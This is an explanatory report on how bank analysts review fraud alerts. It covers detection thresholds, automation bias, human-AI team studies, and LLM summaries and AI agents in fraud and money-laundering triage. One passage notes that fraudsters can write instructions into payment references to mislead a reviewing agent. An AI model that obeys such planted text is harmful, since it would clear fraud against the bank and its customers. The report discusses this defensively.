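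### Separating skill from caution

Analysts who release half the frauds may be unable to recognise fraud, or they may need a lot of evidence before they refuse a payment. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these explanations.

Suppose an analyst reads a file and forms an impression of how suspicious the payment is, expressed as a number. Her impressions of honest payments average 0 and her impressions of frauds average 1.5. Both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the curves overlap and some honest payments look worse than some frauds. The distance between the averages is her sensitivity, here 1.5. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means recall, which is something else.)

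The analyst refuses any payment that seems more suspicious than a set cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more frauds but also refuses more honest customers, and it doesn't change her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell fraudulent payments from honest ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to language models that check recommendations, gives an example of an overseer that would look almost perfect if judged only on the wrong recommendations, because it rejects 99% of them, but it also rejects 58% of the correct ones.

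The best cut-off depends on how common fraud is and what each error costs. Let *d* be the sensitivity and *p* the share of alerts that are fraud. As before, *F* is the cost of refusing an honest payment and *M* the cost of missing a fraud. An impression of *x* multiplies the odds of fraud by e^(*dx* − *d*²/2), and refusing is cheaper once the resulting odds exceed *F*/*M*. Solving for *x* gives:

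cut-off = *d*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*) × *F* / (*p* × *M*)] / *d*

If half the alerts are fraud and both kinds of error cost the same, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is 0.75, halfway between the two averages. The table shows how changing the fraud rate and the costs affects the same analyst.

| Fraud among alerts | Cost of a missed fraud (false refusal = 1) | Best cut-off | Recall | False positive rate |
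|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 15% | 1 | 1.91 | 34% | 3% |
| 15% | 3.75 | 1.03 | 68% | 15% |
| 15% | 5.67 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 15% | 10 | 0.37 | 87% | 36% |

When fraud falls from 50% to 15% of alerts, the share of frauds an analyst catches drops from 77% to 34%, even though she is as skilled as before. If missed frauds and wrong refusals are equally harmful, she is right to become more cautious about refusing. Among 1,000 alerts with 150 frauds, her old cut-off for refusing would produce 227 errors (34 missed frauds and 193 wrong refusals), while the new one produces 123 (99 missed frauds and 24 wrong refusals).

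Missed frauds usually cost more than refused honest payments, however. At 3.75 to 1, the ratio the retailer researchers assumed, the best cut-off gives a recall of 68%. At 5.67 to 1, the higher cost exactly cancels the effect of rarer fraud. At 120 to 1, the ratio in the €4,800 example, the reviewer would have to refuse about 90% of honest payments, so there would be little point in having her read the file.

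A phone call is more useful because it increases sensitivity. In the earlier example, an analyst asked every customer whether they had made the payment. The answer alone had a sensitivity of about 4.8 for unauthorised fraud but zero for scams, because every scam victim said yes.

A bank can calculate sensitivity from real verdicts by converting recall and the false positive rate into positions on the bell curve and subtracting the second from the first. A recall of 77% is 0.75 standard deviations above the middle and a false positive rate of 23% is 0.75 below it, so the sensitivity is 1.5. A team with a recall of 34% and a false positive rate of 10% would have a sensitivity of only 0.9. Telling that team to be more suspicious would raise its recall, but it would also make the team refuse many more honest customers.

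Analysts don't calculate a cut-off. They presumably learn the fraud rate from experience, which can mislead them when feedback is late. Suppose the analyst with a recall of 34% assumes that every payment she released was honest. She has refused about 75 of 1,000 payments, so she takes the fraud rate to be 7.5% instead of the true 15%. The best cut-off for a 7.5% rate would reduce her recall to 18%, which would make fraud seem even rarer. Customers' fraud reports can correct her estimate, but only if somebody passes them on to her.

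### Rare targets

People who search images for rare objects show a similar drop. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

A sensible change in the cut-off for reporting a target could explain much of that. If, when half the trials had a target, participants also gave false alarms on 7% of the trials without one, their sensitivity was about 3. At the lower rate, someone with that sensitivity would miss 53% of targets if they aimed only to minimise errors. A 30% miss rate therefore doesn't prove that participants were careless, though it would still be alarming at an airport, where missing a weapon is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily.

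Attention also seems to lapse when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Mind wandering would reduce sensitivity as well as move the cut-off, so telling people that misses are serious might not be enough.

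*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested the effect of offering unequal rewards for different targets. The unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but how often a target appeared affected performance more than its reward did.

Training doesn't remove the tendency to miss rare targets. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear at most 10% of the time. It also reports that miss rates at work have reached 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

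The results for radiologists and screeners apply best to fraud analysts, who also review long runs of mostly harmless cases and may never learn what they missed. Fraud makes up less than 10% of alerts in some queues, including the hypothetical one with a false positive rate of 0.5%. But analysts read files instead of scanning images, and can look for more evidence if they are unsure, so the size of the drop may be quite different for them.

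### Wrong advice and trained people

Much of the evidence on commission errors comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. When experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

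In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, with and without an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their judgment to match the AI's 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. The reported rate of automation bias is therefore about 7% (38 of 560). That may understate the risk, because experts could make this error only when the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make the errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

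*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave participants from West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public an identification task with AI advice. On easy cases, the West Point group was less likely than the public to follow wrong advice. Professional training may also help fraud analysts, although the two groups probably differed in other ways.

*Bias in the Loop* (Kern and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. They weren't fraud specialists, but banks can easily make one decision take more work than the other. If releasing a payment takes one click and refusing it takes a phone call and a written explanation, a tired analyst has a reason to release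 it.

Checking less isn't always a failing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that if checking every line of a document takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours, a full check saves time only when more than 4.5% of documents contain an error. An AI reviewer in the study checked more as the stated error rate rose, though this doesn't show that people would. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that mistakes blamed on complacency may often come from the complexity of deciding under uncertainty. An analyst who skips a check may have misjudged how often the model is wrong, which could easily happen if she rarely finds out about its errors.

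### Do people improve on the machine?

For a bank, whether analysts improve on the model matters more than whether the model helps analysts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined both questions in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and expressed each performance difference in standard deviations.

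People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as fraud analysts do.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, adding AI improved on their performance by 0.46. When the AI did, adding people made the outcome 0.54 worse than leaving it to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for both.

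| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to know when to distrust the machine, while people who are bad at it seem to override good advice as well as bad.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. They did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 results allowed that comparison. Performance was better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from explanations, but in the newer one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

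The averages don't show whether a particular bank's analysts improve on its model, because results varied widely and few experiments resemble fraud review. They do suggest looking at whether analysts have evidence that the model lacks. An analyst who phones the customer has such evidence, which is a form of division of labour, while one who only rereads the model's inputs may resemble the participants judging hotel reviews.

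### Experiments with finance staff

Gaudeul and colleagues at the EU's Joint Research Centre found that German and Italian professionals followed discriminatory AI advice as readily as neutral advice. In their experiment, 528 members of the public first played the applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender, which stood in for repaying a loan. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

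About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice and tended to prefer women. The neutral AI removed this preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. Because the professionals often overruled both AIs, Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow a machine) rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's own account, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

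The participants worked in relevant jobs, but they made only a dozen choices and received no feedback. In later interviews, they complained that they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had been right, and wanted more guidance on when to overrule it. Fraud analysts see far more cases, but they may not get much better feedback.

Staff can also give good advice too little weight. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 American loan specialists, with 12 years' experience on average, to judge past loan applications whose outcome was known, and paid them ten cents for each correct decision. The specialists were about two percentage points more accurate when they saw the AI's estimated probability of repayment than when they saw no score, and another four points more accurate when they saw only whether the estimate was above 50%.

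The simpler signal contained less information, so the specialists must have been using the full score badly. Some gave too little weight to information from an algorithm. Dreyfuss and Hoong also show that people can make mistakes by treating their own reading of a file as separate evidence when the AI has already used the same facts, as when an analyst counts the new phone twice. In the experiment, the specialists' judgment added nothing to the AI's prediction, so following the AI was the best policy. The same is probably true for a fraud analyst who only reads the screen.

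Other loan staff have corrected an algorithm successfully. In a field experiment on loan evaluations, reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators and an algorithm together outperformed either alone. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the evaluators' gains came from a small number of cases. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons didn't disagree with it much more often, but they chose better moments to do so, typically when those reasons contradicted each other.

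Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* found something similar at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators improved when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. These results are encouraging for fraud review because the decisions were real. A loan file may give staff more chances to notice a contradiction than a card purchase does, which might explain why the retailer's analysts gained so little from explanations.

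How a bank pays its staff can affect whether they look at an AI's explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers, with an AI predicting whether borrowers would default. When their bonus depended on repayment, they wanted the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal discrimination by race or gender.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers' everyday work at a Chinese lender to small businesses. An AI recommended whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then met the applicant for about 30 minutes and made the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit under the officer's terms with the estimated profit under the AI's terms. The officers did better in 52% of cases, but on average their changes to the AI's terms reduced profit by about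 0.5% of the amount lent.

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans. The company had brought officers back partly because the AI was rejecting too many applicants, so these approvals weren't necessarily reckless. Officers added more value when they used information that is hard to put into numbers, such as the explanation for a lawsuit or whether the applicant's family would help. They added less when the case was complex, when they were probably tired, or when they had personal connections to the applicant.

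In July 2024 the company began explicitly judging officers on how many of their loans defaulted. Afterwards, hard-to-measure information became more valuable and personal connections did less harm, but complexity and fatigue did more harm. Accountability may therefore make analysts more careful without giving them the time or energy they need to work carefully.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to a fraud analyst's conditions, with repeated cases, delayed outcomes and consequences for the person deciding. But it wasn't a randomised experiment, and it covers only approved loans, so it can't show how often officers refused good applicants. Su et al. (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a randomised trial of an AI assistant for a bank's loan officers. The trial is due to finish in September 2026 and may provide firmer evidence.

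### False assurance from oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that people make the final decision, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He defines oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. Bank analysts exercise the same kind of judgment when they review fraud alerts.

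Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these rules require. Meaningful oversight usually requires staff to be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too heavily. Judges in the United States can already overrule algorithmic recommendations, but they often do so in harmful ways, such as by detaining defendants whose risk scores favored release. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

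Green's other objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed algorithm look safe. It also shifts the blame from the managers and suppliers who chose the system to the employee who clicked "approve". Green gives the example of Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when criticised, said it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review. A bank could do the same by advertising its model's accuracy to investors and telling a wrongly refused customer that an employee made the decision.

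Green wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the human. Walter (2023) argues similarly in a policy brief for human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

The record may be more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites other successes, such as people taking control of autonomous cars in dangerous situations. But it also reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The article recommends that the law require tests of human oversight,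 which is similar to part of Green's proposal.

Newer evidence also weakens the claim that people simply defer to algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, finds that algorithmic advice had modest effects in laboratory studies and that overrides were common. In one experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. These findings don't weaken Green's argument as a whole, since he also says that people overrule algorithms badly. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that in lending, sending an uncertain case to a person can leave the applicant worse off than the model's own decision would, if the lender overrides a favourable prediction. A review band also sends uncertain cases to people, so a bank can't assume that its analysts improve on the model's decisions in those cases.

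The best reply to Green's criticism, for fraud review, is that an analyst can often settle a case by phone. A judge who disagrees with a risk score is predicting what a defendant will do, which nobody can check at the time. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to analysts who only read the score and the file, and to scams.

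## AI-written case summaries and AI agents in the review

Some analysts now begin an alert by reading a short explanation of why the case looks suspicious, rather than a score and a screen of raw data. The explanation is written by a language model, the kind of AI that writes text. Other systems use an AI agent, a language model that can look up information and carry out several steps by itself. The agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, and may close the alert before any analyst sees it.

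### Written explanations at OCBC

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the Singapore bank OCBC, gives an unusually detailed account of a system that writes explanations. The system looks for money mules, customers whose accounts receive money from fraud victims and quickly pass it on. This is closer to anti-money-laundering work than to payment-fraud review, because the analysts have to judge whether the customer is a suspect.

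Each week a model built from boosted decision trees scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and analysts have time to investigate about 100. The model uses 280 features, such as the ratio of incoming to outgoing money and how the past week's activity compares with the past six months'. Cases that score above 0.8 become alerts. In a test on cases the bank had already reviewed, about one in five money mules scored below that threshold.

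The software uses SHAP, one of the methods the online retailer's analysts had tried, to find the ten features with the largest effect on each alert's score. It sends these features, their values and their effects to a language model, along with instructions to list red flags in plain language, cite only those ten features and not speculate. The analyst can then read, for example, about a sudden rise in incoming money instead of having to interpret a variable name and a number. Analysts had found charts of the same SHAP values slow to interpret.

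OCBC compared three language models on its own hardware, so that customer data never left the bank. Blinded evaluators rated what each model wrote about 20 alerts. The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy, against 3.65 and 2.55 for the others, but only 2.9 for completeness. Common errors across the three models included exaggerating how much a feature had affected an alert's score, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money.

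All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the ratings measure how well a language model explains a correct suspicion. They don't cover what it writes about an honest customer with a high score, the case where an analyst most needs help. The instructions call for suspicious patterns that explain the score, but not for innocent explanations, so a language model that follows them will probably find red flags for the honest customer too.

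One of the two examples that Zhang and colleagues publish may contain such a red flag. It states that "the entity" has been around for over 32 years and suggests that somebody could be misusing established accounts. The customer's age in days is the feature with the most influence on the scoring model, so the language model may have treated the age of a 32-year-old customer as the age of the account. The analyst confirmed that the customer was a mule, so any mistake did no harm in this case.

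### What the higher yield measures

In its first month of live use, with three full-time analysts, the system had a yield of 89%, compared with 61% for the fixed rules it was measured against. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Together these figures imply that analysts confirmed about 269 mules a month instead of 129. (Zhang and colleagues also say that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week for four weeks, which would make 400 alerts, and they don't explain the difference.)

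Most of this improvement probably came from the scoring model, which chooses the cases. The comparison can't show how much the written explanations contributed, because the bank changed both at once. An earlier version that showed analysts the charts without text would have been a better comparison, but the paper doesn't report its yield. The yield also depends on verdicts from analysts who have just read a list of red flags. If the list persuades them, yield can rise even if the alerts are no better.

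### Judging an argument about the case

A language model summarising the €4,800 payment from the earlier example might write that the customer registered a new phone this morning, has never paid this payee before and is sending far more than usual, which is typical of an account takeover. All of this is true, but the score already reflects it, so the chance of fraud is still about 2.3%. An analyst who looked through the account herself might notice that the customer paid the same kitchen firm €50 by card last month for a measuring visit. The summary leaves this out because the scoring model has no feature for it.

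An analyst who starts with an AI-written summary has to find what is wrong with its conclusion, instead of looking at the account and forming her own view. Checking the stated facts is easier than noticing what was left out. In the FCA's experiment on credit decisions, people were good at catching false data but much worse at noticing that the algorithm had ignored relevant facts, even though they had the applicant's details in front of them. An analyst who reads only the summary can't see the missing facts at all.

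Checking also uses up the time the summary is supposed to save. If reading the file takes six minutes and reading the summary takes one, an analyst who compares every claim with the file saves almost nothing. Most of the saving comes from claims she doesn't check. Skipping those checks may be reasonable if the summaries are nearly always right and complete, but a completeness score of 2.9 out of 5 is not very reassuring.

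OCBC's analysts said that the explanations reduced their mental effort and helped them decide quickly whether a prediction was plausible. They also said that the explanations drew their attention to red flags they might not normally monitor, outside the transactions themselves. This feedback doesn't measure whether they caught more of the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which over 90% of non-experts found similar explanations convincing, but a convincing explanation of a wrong score makes the error harder to catch. They also cite a finding that people who read such written explanations could summarise an AI's decisions more accurately than people who saw only SHAP charts.

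To find out whether summaries help people detect errors, researchers have to show them some wrong AI outputs, with and without the summaries. In Microsoft's phishing trial, which came close to this design, security staff who saw an AI tool's verdicts and brief reasons were much more likely to miss malicious emails that the tool had wrongly marked safe. The trial can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdicts. In the larger retailer experiment, SHAP explanations made analysts more confident but not more accurate, and OCBC's texts present the same kind of explanation in sentences. These findings suggest that a fluent summary is more likely to make reviewers agree with the AI faster than to help them find its errors, although none of the findings comes from a controlled test of written summaries on bank alerts.

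Few studies of language models in fraud work involve the people who would use the models. Gabani (2026) reviewed 18 works on fraud and investigation in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* and found evidence from human users in three. None clearly reported the time or cost per decision, or whether the scores were calibrated. Gabani collected works up to May 2026 and notes that bank fraud is poorly represented because most published studies come from universities or concern telecoms fraud. There is also little public evidence about systems in live use, since publishing details could help fraudsters.

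### What an agent does

An AI agent can look for evidence that the scoring model didn't have. In February 2026 the trade news site FinTech Global described Isaac, an agent that the software company WorkFusion sells for reviewing fraud alerts. Isaac collects data from the bank's own systems and from outside services that check devices and identities. It then applies rules and decision trees to the transactions, writes a report with a recommended action and sends it to an analyst. It handles clear-cut alerts automatically and escalates ambiguous ones. According to WorkFusion, analysts at one large financial institution spent over 70% less time on manual research and handled two to three times as many cases. The article doesn't name the institution or give the agent's error rate.

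Agents can also read material that a numerical model can't use, such as notes of earlier phone calls. In the €4,800 case, an agent might find new evidence in a note from last week in which the customer asked about the limit for paying a kitchen firm. But a fraudster can write some of the text an agent reads, like a payment reference, and could include instructions meant to mislead the agent. Gabani found that fraud studies usually don't test for deliberate attacks.

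### Verdicts on doubtful payments

Sharma's study, which used simulated mobile-money payments, also tested an agent on cases with middling scores. The agent used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from 2024 that is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. It could retrieve the payment details, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, information about linked accounts, and the most similar past frauds and legitimate payments. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give its reasons.

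Sharma chose 60 payments, half of them fraudulent, and the agent judged 65.0% of them correctly. Treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud would have been right for 71.7%. The agent departed from that rule in eight cases, correcting two errors and introducing six. It often gave a coherent explanation when it was wrong. Eight cases are too few to prove that the agent is less accurate than the rule. If its changes were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time.

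The agent's tools mostly returned information that the classifier had already used, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. Sharma also tried sending a case to a person if the agent contradicted a fairly decisive score. This rule picked out two cases, both errors by the agent. Even if a person had judged both correctly, only 41 of the 60 cases (68.3%) would have been right, still below the classifier alone. Sharma devised the rule after seeing the results, so it would probably do less well on new cases.

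### Money-laundering alerts and invented evidence

An agent did better in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, which also used synthetic data. The main dataset has over 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of confidential data from the bank Spar Nord. For each alert, the system retrieves relevant policies, customer information, transactions and similar cases. The language model has to cite evidence for its claims and list evidence against its conclusion. A separate program rejects citations that don't exist and amounts that don't match. Finally, the system changes or removes key evidence to test whether the verdict and the reasons change accordingly.

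The study compares the systems by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table converts the published precision and recall into numbers of alerts.

| System | Suspicious alerts escalated, out of 100 | Harmless alerts escalated with them | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78 | 355 | 0.29 |
| Boosted trees | 66 | 91 | 0.51 |
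| Model using links between accounts | 71 | 83 | 0.56 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 134 | 0.41 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | 76 | 0.59 |
| The same, with tests that change the evidence | 75 | 67 | 0.62 |

Without retrieved evidence, the language model did worse than both conventional models. The full system did best overall, but it failed to escalate 25 of every 100 suspicious alerts. If a bank automatically closed every alert the system didn't escalate, no analyst would see those 25. The old rules missed slightly fewer suspicious alerts but raised five times as many false alarms.

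The checks also made the written reasons more reliable. When the language model worked alone, 38% of its citations referred to evidence that didn't exist, compared with 2% for the full system. The rate of numerical errors fell from 11% to 3%, and that of claims about non-existent policies from 14% to 2%. Yet *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* gives the full system only 0.76 out of 1 for adjusting its reasons properly after the researchers removed evidence it had cited. Some citations may therefore refer to real evidence that didn't influence the verdict, and an analyst couldn't detect this by looking them up.

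### Accurate but incomplete traces

The third test, *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), used real cases and a current model. It gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the first clues from 24 cryptocurrency incidents between 2018 and 2025. The agent had to find the related transfers among 5.05 million records from Ethereum, a public blockchain. Tracing money after a known incident differs from deciding whether an alert is fraud, but it requires similar searching.

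On average, 80.8% of the transfers the agent submitted belonged to the case (precision), and it found 59.7% of those it should have found (recall). But in each of the three biggest cases, recall was below 2%, although precision was over 85%. For the theft from the exchange Bybit, the agent submitted 2,085 transfers, of which 94% were correct, but the researchers' data contained 199,518. An analyst could check every transfer on the agent's list, find few mistakes and still miss almost all of the transfers in the case.

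Some of the missing transfers may not matter. In one smaller case, the agent encountered 193 relevant transfers that it didn't submit, and 192 of them had a value of zero. The researchers also limited the agent to 50 rounds of searching, which is few for a case as large as Bybit. They didn't compare it with human investigators, who would presumably also struggle to trace 199,518 transfers by hand. In two other cases, the agent found at least 94% of the relevant transfers, but more than four-fifths of what it submitted was unrelated.

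Asking an agent to check its own work doesn't necessarily help. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that agents reviewing cybersecurity alerts became less accurate overall when they also reviewed their own conclusions within the same line of reasoning. The researchers therefore divided the work among separate components. One plans the investigation, another fetches the records without using a language model, and others challenge and judge the result.

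### Are agents more consistent than tired staff?

AI agents don't get tired or have to finish their alerts before a shift ends, so they can open the device history on the 400th alert of the day as readily as on the first. This matters because human analysts are inconsistent. The retailer's analysts often disagreed about the same payment, and loan officers at the Chinese lender added less value when they were probably tired.

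Sharma's agent was consistent in this sense, consulting the same four sources in the same order in all 60 investigations. It also made the same error in all eight disagreements with the classifier, answering "not fraud" when the classifier's score indicated fraud and citing the payment's similarity to legitimate ones. In one case it described the score as the strongest evidence and noted that nine different senders had paid the receiving account, but still cleared a fraudulent withdrawal of about 411,567. It never escalated a case.

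A repeated error like this is easier to find and correct than the scattered mistakes of a tired analyst. But a fraudster who discovers it can exploit it every time until somebody corrects it.

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared advice from seven language models and 1,201 people on invented investments, some of them fraudulent. People endorsed the fraudulent investments 13–14% of the time, while the models never did. People were also more likely than the models to drop their warnings when the investor pushed back. Bank analysts may face similar pressure in scam cases, when a customer insists that everything is fine.

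The people were members of the public, not bank staff, and many of the frauds were obvious, with mathematically impossible returns. The language models were also more cautious in general. They endorsed only 44% of the safest investments, such as government bond funds, while people endorsed 78%. The models gave almost no false fraud warnings about these investments, but part of their advantage may reflect a reluctance to endorse anything. They also differed in how well their warnings held up under pressure. GPT-4o mini began with strong warnings but weakened them sharply after one round.

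Perhaps a better argument for agents is that they can review cases that nobody has time for. OCBC's analysts see about 100 of more than 20,000 scored cases a week. The Dutch central bank examined seven banks and payment firms and found that some limited their detection systems to fit the number of alerts their staff could handle (DNB, 2026). It didn't find that they had missed fraud as a result. An agent that is less accurate than an analyst could still be useful on cases below the threshold, because nobody would otherwise review them. The argument doesn't apply to alerts that analysts already have time to read.

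### What banks were using by late 2026

None of the 13 banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops used generative AI to detect fraud. In February 2026 Machado said that the large banks the ECB supervises were increasingly using generative AI, mainly in IT operations, legal and document analysis, and work such as customer support. Reviewing fraud alerts was not among the main uses Machado named. The ECB plans to look more closely at generative AI as part of its priorities for 2026–28.

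DNB's examination, published in June 2026, found that the seven firms combine fixed rules with machine learning in various ways. It doesn't mention agents that review alerts. One firm uses a chatbot to write personalised warnings for customers, rather than text for analysts, and tracks how many customers then cancel the payment. Neither publication is a full survey, and banks may have adopted agents since.

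OCBC is therefore the clearest example of a bank using AI-written explanations in live alert review. Commonwealth Bank of Australia also has an AI agent in operation, which searches payment data for new fraud patterns and writes rules to intercept them, according to CommBank (2026). These rules can change which payments become alerts, but the agent doesn't review the alerts. The Business Council of Australia's *Deploying AI at scale to help protect customers against scams* describes the bank's agentic AI as "human supervised". This could mean that staff test each new rule before it goes live, or only that someone monitors the system on a dashboard.

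*Anthropic and FIS to launch Financial Crimes AI Agent* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic and FIS, which supplies technology to banks, are developing an agent to investigate money-laundering alerts. It is meant to gather evidence across a bank's systems and highlight the riskier cases. FIS said in May that BMO and Amalgamated Bank would be among the first to deploy it, with broader availability planned for the second half of 2026. The announcement does not show that either bank has it in live use. Payments Industry Intelligence's *FIS and Anthropic take aim at banks’ AML burden* says that human compliance teams will remain responsible for final decisions. If the agent does cut an investigation from hours to minutes, the teams will make most of those decisions on evidence that the agent selected.

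## Errors that alert review cannot see

Staff can correct mistakes only in the alerts they open. A fraud with a low score raises no alert, and a payment that never enters the monitoring system gets no score. Other errors occur in the alerts staff review every day, but can be detected only by comparing thousands of cases.

### Cases that never reach an analyst

In the first example of 10,000 payments, five of the 20 frauds scored below the threshold and analysts released another three. The bank learns about these eight mainly from its customers, but *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their card statements. Each unreported fraud raises the recall that the bank measures. If victims report only six of the eight, the bank will count 18 frauds instead of 20 and calculate its recall as 12 in 18, or 67%, when the true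 figure is 60%.

Wrong automatic refusals are even harder to count. A refused payment doesn't go through, so no later loss can show whether it was fraudulent. Suppose the system refuses 100 payments, 30 of them legitimate. If six of those 30 customers complain and the others use another card, the bank's records will show six errors, a fifth of the true number.

A payment can also go unscored because it never reaches the model. A well-documented case concerns money laundering rather than payment fraud. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Metro Bank in the UK failed to monitor over 60 million transactions, about 6% of its total, between June 2016 and December 2020. They were worth more than £51 billion.

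Most of the gap came from a single error. To monitor a transaction, Metro's system needed records of the customer, the account and the transaction. When a customer opened an account and used it the same day, the bank's software left the account record out of the data feed. The monitoring system then rejected all the account's transactions until the account record next changed. The error affected about 166,000 accounts and over 46.5 million transactions. Metro found it in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to its core banking records.

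Metro's analysts could have judged every alert correctly without closing this gap, because the failure was in data and management, not in the model. Junior staff noticed in 2017 and 2018 that the system was rejecting records, and they tried to warn their managers. A steering group agreed in January 2018 to review the problem, but the final minutes left that decision out, and the group didn't discuss the problem again until April 2019.

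When Metro reviewed the missed transactions, it sent the authorities 153 more reports of suspicious activity and told 43 customers that it would close their accounts. It had already filed 1,403 reports about customers included in the review, so it had noticed some of these customers despite the gap. The FCA fined the bank £16.7 million.

Since December 2020, Metro has compared the number of records it sends to the monitoring system with the number the system accepts or rejects. A mismatch shows that records were lost. But the totals match even when the system rejects records, so somebody still has to look through the rejections.

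Hickman and Rose's *Metro Bank*, a law firm's commentary, says that the FCA criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC, Santander and Metro within three years, and that faulty data feeds seem to be a recurring problem. The US government imposed a far larger penalty than Metro's, $3 billion, on TD Bank in October 2024 for failures in its money-laundering controls, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Fines Metro Bank $21 Million for Money Laundering Protection Lapses*. Only a few banks in the ECB's workshops reported that they applied data management standards effectively and adjusted them for AI.

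### Late and missing outcomes

A fraud model learns from past payments labelled with a recorded outcome of "fraud" or "honest". The evidence behind the label depends on what the bank did with the payment. Researchers call such labels selective.

| What happened to the payment | If it was fraud | If it was honest |
|---|---|---|
| It went through without an alert | The bank finds out if the customer reports it | The bank assumes so if nobody reports it |
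| An analyst released it | The bank finds out if the customer reports it | The bank has the verdict, and no report contradicts it |
| An analyst refused it | The bank has the analyst's verdict | The wrong verdict stands unless the customer objects |
| The system refused it | The bank often has only the score | The refusal stands unless the customer objects |

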